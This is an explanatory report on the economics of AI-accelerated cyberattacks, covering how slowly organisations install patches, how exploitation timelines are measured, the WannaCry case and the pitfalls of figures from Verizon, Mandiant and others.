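# Slow patching and cheap exploits: the economics of AI-accelerated cyberattacks

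## What happens between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair?

When a software maker learns of a security flaw in its product, it corrects the code and releases the correction as an update, or patch. The patch protects only those who install it, and many organisations take weeks or months to do so. In that time, attackers can work out how to exploit the flaw and search for systems that still have it. This used to require scarce and expensive specialists. AI systems can now do much of the work, in some tests for a few dollars, which makes slow patching a greater risk.

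A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), use of the flaw must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an intruder can read data, alter it or put the system out of action, so a bug that only annoys users does not qualify. The CVE Program is a voluntary international scheme that gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities numbers, such as CVE-2017-12628, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and many of these organisations are software makers that number the flaws in their own products.

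### From discovery to installation

William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh published a life-cycle model of vulnerabilities in 2000. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) use a later list of dates, adapted from a 2015 framework. On the defenders' side, someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor (the company or project that makes the product). The vendor acknowledges the report, releases a patch and discloses the flaw, and users install the patch. On the attackers' side, the list includes the day someone publishes code that uses the flaw and the day someone first observes a real attack.

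Discovery is the least clear of these. Often nobody knows exactly when it happened, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair. The first discoverer may be a criminal or a spy agency that tells no one, and is now sometimes an AI system. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Mozilla's figure of 271 bugs that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview identified for a single version of the Firefox browser.

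Someone who reports a flaw to the vendor commonly accepts an embargo, agreeing to keep the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. The vendor first checks the claim, a routine described in Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017). A CVE number can exist during the embargo without any details attached. For example, *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces CVE-2017-12628, a flaw in the mail server Apache James. Its empty record dates from early August 2017, and the corrected version and the announcement both came out on 19 October.

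Writing the patch can be slow. *Talos* (2017), a paper on stopgap protections, divides the job into triage, construction and regression testing, which checks that the fix has not broken anything else. For eight vulnerabilities that took more than a day to fix, construction took 89% of the time. Developers made five attempts to fix one flaw in the file server ProFTPD, the last 96 days after the first. On average, the patches in the sample arrived about a month and a half after disclosure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that about 80% of vulnerabilities have a patch ready on the day of disclosure. Different starting points help explain the gap, because *Talos* sometimes counted from the bug report, and a vendor working under embargo can spend months on a patch and still publish it with the announcement.

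After a patch is released, users still have to install it. Patch latency is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system, so it can differ for every system that needs the patch. CSET judged installation to be the slow stage of the process and the one where improvement would help most. It is also the stage least visible to outsiders. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined public, machine-readable records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98%, a dated patch for only 15.7%, and no dates for reports to the vendor. They did not try to calculate installation times because each organisation holds those dates and they are not public.

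### What attackers do in the meantime

An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Attackers have to develop one, deploy it against systems that still have the flaw, and then turn the access into something they want, for example by demanding a ransom or selling stolen data. They only have to develop the exploit once per vulnerability, but they have to repeat much of the remaining work for each victim.

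Exploit development happens in stages. A proof of concept shows that an exploit is possible but may not be ready for real attacks. Researchers and vendors regularly exchange proofs of concept because they help the vendor write the patch, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US cyber defence agency, CISA. Pesoli and colleagues stress that a proof of concept can fall well short of a usable attack tool. An input that crashes a program may not give an attacker any control over it, and an exploit that works on a test machine can fail against a well-defended target. Prices reflect this difference. In 2024, one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, and it was paying for exclusive, working exploits rather than bug reports.

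A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists. An n-day is already public and has a patch, but attackers can still exploit it on systems where the owner has not installed the patch. N-days appeal to attackers because the vendor has already announced that the flaw exists and which product it affects, so they don't have to search for it.

The patch reveals more than the announcement does. Anyone who has both versions can compare the old code with the new, and the differences show where the vendor made the repair and often suggest what was wrong. Vendors have no good way to prevent this, since attackers can get the update like everyone else. In open-source projects, attackers may even see the repair before ordinary users receive it. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) traced security fixes through the Firefox project as it then worked. Developers put the patch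 into a public code repository, tested it, copied it into the release versions, and only then shipped the update. The project sometimes announced the vulnerability weeks later, when most users had updated, but the changed code was already public. Understanding changed code takes labour and skill, and Pesoli and colleagues expect language models to make tasks such as reading unfamiliar code cheaper.

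Older data suggest how much publicity helps attackers. In a 2012 study summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The sample is small, and because patches and announcements often come out together, the rise does not show which of the two attackers learned from. Still, it is consistent with attackers using a secret flaw against a few chosen targets and attacking most victims after it is disclosed.

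Time-to-exploit measures how quickly attackers act. It is the time from either the patch's release or the vulnerability's publication to the first known exploitation, and a figure means little unless the reader knows which starting point it uses. The value is negative for zero-days because the attacks came first, so an average that combines zero-days and n-days describes neither group.

### Lists and scores

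Organisations receive more patches than they can install at once, so they rank them. Three public tools help with this, and each measures something different.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity on a scale from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) site, warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". The base score, the part the database supplies, describes the flaw's innate characteristics and doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking it. If a vendor publishes no details about a vulnerability, the database's staff assume the worst and assign a 10.0.

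The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center contrasts this with CVSS, which rates theoretical impact. The EPSS model learns from about 1,400 signals, including exploit databases and reports of attacks. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, which trains the model and sells support for it, argues that an organisation that patches everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher may have to act on more than half of all published vulnerabilities, although attackers will use only a small fraction of those. On the company's own measure, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1.0, the June 2026 version scored 0.633, up from 0.514. If AI suddenly makes exploits much easier to develop, EPSS will underrate flaws that attackers did not previously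 find worth the effort, at least until new attacks reach its training data.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited or tried to exploit. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. Scanning and published proofs of concept do not count. US federal agencies have had to fix listed flaws by set deadlines, under rules that CISA (2026) revised in June. The catalogue held 1,766 entries on 3 November 2026, about 0.5% of all CVE records. CISA lists only flaws that it has evidence for and that suit its purpose, so the true share of vulnerabilities that attackers use is higher, by an unknown amount.

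### WannaCry, March to May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks victims' devices or files and demands payment. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries from 12 May 2017. It spread from machine to machine without anyone's help by using a vulnerability in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation.

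The criminals' exploit had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). A group called the Shadow Brokers listed the agency's stolen tools in January, and Microsoft released a patch in March. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that Microsoft thanked many people for reporting other flaws that month but named nobody for this one, and that the NSA had presumably known since January that the tools might come out. The group published the tools in April, prompting an alert that is now in the archive of the US agency CISA as *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017).

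| Date in 2017 | Days after the patch | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | Microsoft releases the patch | Microsoft |
| 17 March | 3 | NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, asks English hospital trusts to install it | National Audit Office |
| 14 April | 31 | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | CISA |
| 28 April | 45 | NHS Digital sends a second alert | National Audit Office |
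| 12 May | 59 | WannaCry spreads; in the evening a researcher activates a "kill switch" that stops it from locking devices | National Audit Office |

By the day of the attack, the patch was more than eight weeks old. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) stated that computers with automatic updates switched on were already protected. The attack still affected at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 34 of which lost access to devices, and infected 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that 19,494 appointments were cancelled, extrapolating from the 6,912 it had counted and the usual rate of follow-up visits.

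Obsolete software explains only a minor part of this. About 5% of the health service's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches until the attack led it to make an exception. Some of those machines were scanners that the hospitals could not update themselves. But most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, a supported system for which the March patch was available. NHS Digital had no power to make a trust install it, and before 12 May the Department of Health had no formal way to find out which trusts had. A properly managed firewall would also have kept WannaCry out, even from unpatched machines. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44% of general practices had the necessary patches, though that figure may include some that had patched earlier. NHS England and the practices' IT suppliers spent that weekend installing them, which suggests that some of the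 earlier delay came from priorities rather than technical obstacles.

The case is unusual in that the criminals did not have to study the patch or develop the core exploit. A state agency had already paid for that work, and the Shadow Brokers had put the stolen exploit online. The 31 days between the patch and the public exploit reflect when the Shadow Brokers published it, not how long a skilled attacker would have needed to develop it. WannaCry therefore fairly illustrates what happens when the attacker's development cost falls to almost nothing and many owners have not yet patched.

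The potential harm can be measured by exposure, the number of system-days during which a system is unpatched and a working exploit for it exists. If the exploit appears after the patch is released but before it is installed, a single system's exposure is the number of days from the exploit's appearance to the patch's installation. A Windows 7 computer still unpatched on 12 May had accumulated 28 days of exposure since the exploit became public, and a hospital with 1,000 such computers had accumulated 28,000 system-days. If a criminal had been able to produce the exploit one day after the patch was released, the same hospital would have reached 58,000 system-days without patching any more slowly.

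Cheap exploits could change more than the number of days, since they may also make it worthwhile to exploit more vulnerabilities and attack more victims. If the attacker's steps become cheap while patch installation stays slow, what grows, and by how much?

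## How long do organisations take to install patches?

Cheap exploits can do more harm the longer systems stay unpatched. Most public data on patching times come from companies that scan their customers' networks for vulnerable software. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines scan results from more than 13,000 organisations. It counts only flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, including old ones. Organisations have more reason to fix these than most other flaws because attackers have already used them, so patching in general is probably slower.

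In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities that scanners found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. They left 16% entirely unfixed, up from 12%, and patched the remaining 58% on only some of the affected machines. The median time to fix a vulnerability on every affected machine rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 different KEV vulnerabilities to fix, up from 11 the year before. These figures come from scanners, not from managers' answers, although Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes the organisations as "polled".

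The rise from 32 to 43 days may overstate the slowdown. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), 32 days was the median for edge devices only, such as VPN gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. The median for the whole KEV catalogue was 38 days. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* also linked the 32 days to edge devices. The 2026 edition gives 32 days as the previous year's result without mentioning that it covered only those devices. Unless Verizon recalculated the earlier figure, the like-for-like increase is five days rather than eleven.

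### Why the median is 43 days when most fixes are incomplete

Organisations complete only 26% of fixes, and the median time of 43 days appears to cover only those. Verizon plots the number of days until full remediation, which an unfinished case doesn't have. The plot covers 10,597 cases, apparently companies, while the count of KEV vulnerabilities per organisation covers 13,773. Many of the roughly 3,200 organisations missing from the plot had probably not finished fixing a single KEV vulnerability.

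Suppose an organisation has 100 KEV vulnerabilities and has fully fixed 26 of them by the end of the year. If 13 of those fixes took up to 43 days and the other 13 took longer, the median for the 26 is about 43 days. But the organisation had fixed only 13 of its 100 vulnerabilities by day 43. Nobody can yet calculate a median for all 100, because fewer than half have been fixed.

Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, because we know only how long each has lasted so far. Leaving them out makes patching look faster than it is, especially for recent flaws. A vulnerability that a scanner finds in December can enter that year's median only if someone fixes it within weeks. Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter (2026), in *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9*, warn that this can make patching appear to improve in the latest years of a dataset.

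The 26% counts only vulnerabilities that an organisation patched on every affected machine, so the share of machines patched could be much higher. If an organisation has 14 affected machines and each has a 91% chance of getting the patch, independently of the others, the chance that all 14 get it is only 27%. Real machines aren't independent, but the example shows how most machines can be patched while most vulnerabilities remain partly open. In Verizon's 2025 edition, organisations did better on edge devices, fully fixing about 54% of the vulnerabilities. This may be partly because many organisations have only one or two such devices, which makes partial fixes less common.

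### How to read a survival curve

A survival curve avoids the problem by including systems that have not been patched yet. It shows the share of systems still unpatched on each day after some starting date. The curve starts at 100% and falls as owners install the patch. The day it crosses 50% is the median time to patch for all systems. If the curve flattens out before reaching zero, the remaining systems are the long tail, which almost nobody is patching any more.

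In the following example, ten systems need a patch and their owners patch four. Observation ends on day 15 for one of the unpatched systems, perhaps because the scanner found it late in the year, and on day 60 for the other five.

| Day | Event | Unpatched systems under observation just before | Estimated share still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One system patched | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 10 | One system patched | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
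| 15 | Observation of one system ends | 8 | 80% |
| 20 | One system patched | 7 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 40 | One system patched | 6 | 69% × 5/6 = 57% |
| 60 | Observation of five systems ends | 5 | 57% |

The median for the four systems that were patched is 15 days. The median for all ten systems is more than 60 days, because an estimated 57% are still unpatched when observation ends. The calculation includes the system that disappeared on day 15 up to that day, and assumes that it would afterwards have been patched at the same rate as the systems still under observation.

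Verizon's 2026 report includes a survival curve for KEV vulnerabilities, based on more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. Each record is one vulnerability on one machine, which Verizon calls an instance. In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after a week. After 28 days, 35% were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. The 2025 curve levelled off at 9%, or about 47 million instances.

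This curve crosses 50% between day 7 and day 28, well before day 43, even though it includes the unfinished cases. The figures differ because the survival curve counts each machine as soon as someone patches it, whereas full remediation isn't complete until the last machine is patched. The 43-day figure is also a median of company medians, so a small company counts as much as a multinational, while large networks dominate the survival curve.

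Neither figure is strictly patch latency, because neither is measured from the patch's release. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), a Qualys article about the same data, starts the curve when CISA adds the vulnerability to the catalogue, while Verizon's text refers to time after detection. The patch may already have been available for months at either point, so a machine patched a week after the listing could have been vulnerable for much longer.

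Total exposure usually depends more on the long tail of slow patches than on the median patching time. Suppose 1,000 machines have a vulnerability with a working exploit. Their owners patch 910 of them after 20 days on average and leave the other 90 unpatched for a year. The 910 machines contribute 18,200 machine-days of exposure, and the 90 contribute 32,850, or 64% of the total. Patching the 910 twice as fast would cut the total by 18%, whereas patching half of the 90 after 20 days would cut it by 30% and hardly change the median.

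Attackers keep using some old vulnerabilities. With data from Empirical Security, Verizon examined 991 KEV vulnerabilities with detectable exploitation in the previous 12 months. Nearly half were attacked on 96% of days on average, and 80% of that group had received their CVE numbers before 2024. Other old flaws become less dangerous once attacks on them stop. In Verizon's model, the chance that attackers return to a vulnerability halves after about 30 days without attacks, and after about a year it is no higher than if nobody had ever exploited it. The long tail of unpatched flaws is therefore most dangerous where attackers still use them. A low median patching time offers more protection against an attack that spreads widely in the first few weeks after a patch is released, as WannaCry would have done if its exploit had been available sooner.

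### Why other measurements differ

Studies of patching report medians from days to years, mostly because they measure different things. The 2019 paper *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* cites research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute on almost 300 companies. The median time to remediation was 100 days, and the companies took 392 days from discovery to fix 75% of vulnerabilities. The difference between 100 days and 43 days doesn't show that patching has become twice as fast since 2019, because the earlier research covered vulnerabilities in general. Attackers never use most of those, so the companies had less reason to hurry.

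Organisations take longer still to fix flaws in software they write themselves. Veracode's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Reveals About the State of Application Security* (2026) reports that organisations took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in the three most common categories. That includes the time to write the patch, since no vendor supplies one.

Some often-quoted figures measure when patches were released, not how long users took to install them. A 2015 study by Nappa and colleagues looked at how patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities spread. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) summarises one of its results as a median of 11 days, and a maximum of 118, between patch releases. The same paper cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that 30 days after disclosure, developers had still not patched 26.4% of the security issues studied in open-source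 projects.

Sinterhauf and colleagues report the longest figure, a median of 1,668 days to a patch for critical vulnerabilities. They used the date of the last change to a vulnerability's database record as a substitute for the patch date, so a correction to a ten-year-old record counts as a patch that arrived ten years late. The result is also hard to reconcile with CSET's estimate that about 80% of vulnerabilities have a patch on the day of disclosure. It is better to ignore the 1,668-day figure as a measure of patching speed.

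Patching also varies by type of product. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) groups KEV vulnerabilities by product and finds that, in nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines or other assets had not been fixed. Development tools had the highest unfixed share, followed by hypervisors (software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine) and tools for managing computers remotely. Tenable, Qualys and Veracode all sell security products and contributed data to Verizon's report. Their customers pay for scanning, so organisations that don't scan may well be slower to patch.

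### Why installation takes so long

On a home computer, installing a patch may only require a restart. An organisation first has to find out where it uses the affected software, which is difficult when the flaw is in a library, a component that developers build into other programs. Sinterhauf and colleagues state that patches for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, were available within two days, but that affected companies took more than six months on average to fix it. They attribute this to the number of products that depended on the library and to a lack of automatic tools for finding it. An organisation whose inventory omits an affected server can patch it within a day of discovering it and still be months late.

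Customers may also have to wait for their suppliers. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j, had patches within days, but many organisations used the library only as part of someone else's product. Each supplier had to update its product before the customer could install anything. Measuring from the library's patch date therefore makes these customers seem slower to install updates than they were. In other cases customers have no update they can install, as with the hospital scanners that English trusts could not update themselves before WannaCry.

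Once an organisation has a patch, it has to check that the patch won't break anything. In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson, the security chief at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues that AI is making it faster to write patches but that people and procedures still limit the later steps. These include checking the fix, testing for new faults, scheduling the release, deploying it and confirming that users have installed it. Caution is reasonable, given that ProFTPD's developers needed five attempts to fix one flaw. A faulty update can stop a factory or a hospital system, and the staff who installed it will get the blame, whereas an attack on an unpatched machine may never come.

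The need to limit downtime can also delay patches. Some systems have to restart to complete an update, and organisations often allow this only at fixed times, known as change windows. If the window comes once a month, a patch that just misses it waits a month, even if it takes ten minutes to install. Restarting a hypervisor can interrupt every virtual machine on it, which may be one reason for the poor results in Tenable's data.

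All of this takes staff time, and so does deciding which patches are urgent. Atkinson suggests an organisation should be able to tell quickly whether it has the affected component, whether an attacker could reach it and whether some other protection already blocks the attack. Public help with such decisions is shrinking relative to the number of flaws. The staff of the US National Vulnerability Database added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have given priority to vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue and to software that matters most to the US government. Organisations with few security staff are likely to find other flaws harder to assess without those details.

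Technical obstacles can't explain all of the delay, because organisations are slow to fix even problems that need no patch. Verizon looked at cloud accounts where suppliers hadn't set up multifactor authentication properly, so a password alone might be enough to log in. The suppliers took about a month to resolve half of the cases, and about 32% remained unresolved long after that. Changing a setting needs much less testing than installing new software, so the similar delay suggests that unclear responsibility and competing priorities also matter. Some delay is deliberate, since an organisation may reasonably leave a machine unpatched if attackers can't reach it.

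The evidence doesn't show how many days each of these causes adds. Sinterhauf and colleagues name complex and outdated systems, limited resources and incomplete automation, but their data come from vulnerability databases, which contain nothing about an organisation's staff or when it allows system changes. Their three case studies illustrate the causes without ranking them. The relative importance of the causes matters for policy, because a stricter deadline might help at an organisation that gives patching low priority but do little for a hospital waiting for a supplier.

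### More vulnerabilities or less effort?

Verizon and Qualys both attribute the 2025 slowdown to the volume of vulnerabilities to fix. Abbasi writes that defenders' effort "did not regress" and that the number of KEV instances outgrew their capacity. The table shows the underlying data. The 45%, the 80 million and the last row are calculations from the published figures.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
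|---|---|---|---|
| KEV instances | 68.7 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 31 million (45%) | 80 million (27%) | 184 million (35%) |
| Closed within 28 days | 38 million | 216 million | 343 million |

Organisations closed about 59% more instances within 28 days in 2025 than in 2024, but the total number of instances rose by 78%. The number of organisations in the data stayed roughly the same, so new customers don't explain the increase. These figures are evidence against a general decline in effort.

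However, volume alone does not fully explain the slowdown. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of instances rose by 145%, from 120.8 million to 295.8 million, yet organisations patched faster. In 2025, when they slowed down, the percentage increase was smaller. They may have reached the limit of their capacity that year, since the increase was larger in absolute terms. The new vulnerabilities may also have affected products that are harder to patch. The number of instances is a poor measure of work, because one automated update can close thousands of them, while a single server that is difficult to patch can take a week.

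Abbasi also points out that the median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days. This is weaker evidence than it looks. At least 60% of all instances were still open after a week, so the 9-day median probably covers only closed instances. If so, it has the same flaw as the 43-day figure. A team that always patches the newest vulnerabilities first could keep its median at 9 days while its backlog grew every month.

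Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, describe this kind of build-up mathematically. They treat vulnerabilities as jobs in a queue. If N(t) is the number of open vulnerabilities at time t, V(t) the number that arrive, and D(t) and L(t) the numbers that defenders patch and attackers exploit, then

N(t+1) = N(t) + V(t) − D(t) − L(t),

with a minimum of zero. Defenders have a limited number of workers and a maximum total rate of work. A team that can fix 100 vulnerabilities a week has no lasting backlog if 90 arrive. If 130 arrive and attackers exploit none, the backlog grows by 30 every week, although the team works as hard as before. A modest increase in volume can therefore have a large effect once a team is near its limit.

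Yun and colleagues tested the model on a dataset of more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The repair times were heavy-tailed, meaning very long delays were much more common than in a bell-shaped distribution. They proved that, with such delays, events continue to affect the backlog long afterwards. The data cover repairs by developers, not installation by users, but Qualys's 9% tail suggests that installation has a similar problem.

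Four years of stable first-week results show what organisations achieve with their present procedures, so Verizon goes too far in suggesting that they may be a kind of "speed of light" for patching. Organisations can also start patching before CISA lists a vulnerability and the measured period begins. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million instances this early, 30% more than in 2024, although the share fell from 17% to 12% as the total grew. Abbasi concludes more narrowly that human approval and change windows set the limit, and recommends automatic remediation, which Qualys has a commercial interest in promoting. Automatic updates did protect Windows computers from WannaCry, but that example is less relevant to equipment that no one can restart without warning.

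All these data end in 2025, before the recent growth in AI-assisted vulnerability discovery could have had much effect. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 new CVE records in 2026, according to Atkinson. But it estimates that only about 7% of this year's disclosures are in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score above 10%, and that the number organisations need to act on has stayed nearly flat. If that is right, choosing better which vulnerabilities to patch could make up for much of the staff shortage. However, if cheaper exploits lead attackers to use more of the other 93%, organisations will have more to patch even if the number of new vulnerabilities stops rising.

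## How soon are vulnerabilities exploited, and what do the figures measure?

The harm from slow patching depends on how soon attackers act. The best-known measurements come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. On average, attackers first exploited vulnerabilities 63 days after the patch in 2018 and, by Mandiant's estimate, seven days before the patch in 2025. The average combines zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, with n-days, which they first exploit afterwards, so it doesn't show that installing every patch on the day of release would be too late. Some of the fall in the average may also come from changes in what researchers detect and count.

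### Mandiant's average

Mandiant averages the number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, counting zero-days as negative values. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* reports a mean of 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. The mean fell to 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. It reached −1 day in 2024, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates it at −7 days for 2025.

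The time-to-exploit sample contains only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A Google forum post, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), reports that the 2023 sample consisted of 138 flaws disclosed that year, 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. Mandiant does not count flaws in discontinued products as zero-days. M-Trends 2026 also draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations, but Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* attributes the time-to-exploit series to Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks exploited flaws more widely.

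The typical exploited flaw in this sample was a zero-day well before the mean fell below zero, which some readers treat as a turning point. In 2023, 70% of the flaws were zero-days, so attackers had reached the median flaw before its patch, yet the mean was still +5 days. Zero-days were already a majority in earlier years, at 61% to 62%, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. In *The find-fix asymmetry*, xm4ch1ne (2026) confuses the mean with the median by writing that a negative value means attackers reached the median exploited vulnerability before its patch.

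### How a mean turns negative

Suppose researchers record ten exploited vulnerabilities in each of two years. Attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and n-days 20 days after it. The only difference is that the second year has two more zero-days and two fewer n-days.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days, at −30 days each | 3 | 5 |
| N-days, at +20 days each | 7 | 5 |
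| Sum of the ten values | −90 + 140 = 50 | −150 + 100 = −50 |
| Mean of all ten | +5 days | −5 days |
| Mean of the n-days | +20 days | +20 days |

The overall mean falls by ten days and turns negative, although organisations have as long as before to install the patch for an n-day. A single long espionage campaign can have the same effect. If attackers had used one of the three zero-days in year 1 for 130 days before the patch instead of 30, that year's mean would also have been −5 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid the problem by reporting positive and negative intervals separately.

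In Mandiant's data, both the mix of zero-days and n-days and the speed of exploitation seem to have changed. Between 2021–22 and 2023, the mean time to exploit fell by 27 days while the zero-day share rose by eight or nine percentage points. The change in mix could explain the whole fall only if attackers exploited the average n-day 300 to 340 days later, relative to the patch, than the average zero-day. That gap is very large, so attackers probably also began exploiting n-days sooner. CPO Magazine reports that in earlier years attackers first exploited at least a quarter of flaws more than six months after disclosure, whereas only two of the 41 n-days in 2023 took that long. Of those 41, attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

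Even this comparison probably exaggerates the change. Mandiant published its 2023 analysis in October 2024, when a flaw from December 2023 was only about ten months old. If attackers first used such a flaw in 2025, the analysis does not include it. Attackers had had more time to exploit the 2021 flaws in the previous sample.

A zero-day's value in the average is also a poor guide to when most of its victims are attacked. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server in 2025 before Microsoft released the patch, and three more began afterwards. Prompt patching would have been too late for the earlier groups' victims but could have protected organisations from the other three. This matches the much older finding that attacks multiply once a zero-day becomes public.

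### Other measures of time-to-exploit

Other organisations use the same term, or similar ones, for different quantities. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which is larger than CISA's. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 from the first half of 2026. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) uses the date CISA added a flaw to its KEV catalogue. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains the method behind a website that tracks time-to-exploit from 2018 onwards. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that the mean time-to-exploit fell from over 700 days to 44 in 2025.

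| Source | Starting event | Endpoint | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher and earlier Mandiant reports | Patch release | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws that Google tracks; 138 for 2023 | Mean 63 days (2018–19), estimated −7 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws of any age with first evidence in the period | On or before publication: 29% (2025), 23% (first half of 2026); median 120 days, then 80 |
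| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing in CISA's catalogue | Apparently newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 to 10 | Median 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025); mean 61.0, then 28.5 |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest exploitation date, sometimes estimated from exploit code | Exploited flaws, by the year in their CVE number | Median 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Public disclosure | Earliest dated evidence, without bulk listings | 2,389 flaws with evidence after disclosure | Median 298 days |
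| AlgeriaTech | Disclosure, apparently | Not defined | Not defined | Mean 44 days (2025) |

For 2025, VulnCheck reports a median time to exploitation of 120 days, and Rapid7 reports 5. Both can be right. If attackers first used a flaw from 2019 in 2025, VulnCheck counts it as about six years, while a sample of newly disclosed flaws leaves it out. Rapid7 also stops counting when CISA lists the flaw, so if CISA halved the time it took to list flaws, Rapid7's median would fall even if the attacks didn't change.

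The measures that start from publication don't show whether a patch existed. An open-source project may release a patch weeks before anyone publishes the CVE record. An attack in those weeks counts as "on or before publication", but an organisation that updated promptly would have been safe. Zero Day Clock still calls all such cases zero-days.

### Has time-to-exploit collapsed?

Zero Day Clock shows the steepest fall in time to exploitation, from a median of 771 days to zero. Much of the fall comes from the way the site groups exploited flaws, which is by the year in their CVE numbers. When the site was audited in May 2026, attackers had had about eight years to start using flaws numbered in 2018, but at most about 16 months for those numbered in 2025. None of the 2025 flaws could therefore have taken 771 days to be exploited.

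Suppose attackers' behaviour never changes, and they start ten attacks on each year's flaws, after 0, 0, 5, 30, 90, 200, 400, 700, 1,000 and 1,500 days. Once all ten have started, the median is 145 days. After one year, researchers can see only the first six, and the median is about 18 days, so the most recent years will always seem fastest. The patching data at least includes machines that are still unpatched, because scanners record them, but this dataset leaves out flaws that attackers have not yet used.

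The early years have a separate problem, because CISA's catalogue began in November 2021 and a flaw from 2018 could not enter it until about three years after publication. To correct for this, Zero Day Clock uses dates of exploit code for older flaws, so its early and recent values partly measure different events. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, adds that the site defines its endpoint as confirmed exploitation in one place and as the availability of an exploit in another. Jericho works on a competing database, Flashpoint's VulnDB, which recorded 89 zero-days for 2024, while Zero Day Clock recorded 320.

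A small classification error can greatly change the number of vulnerabilities that appear to have been exploited before disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first counted 458, but a data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as a real attack. Correcting this reduced the count to 86. Even in the final data, 2,401 of the 3,756 exploitation dates are the days a catalogue listed the flaw, and only 875 come from direct observation by decoy or monitoring systems.

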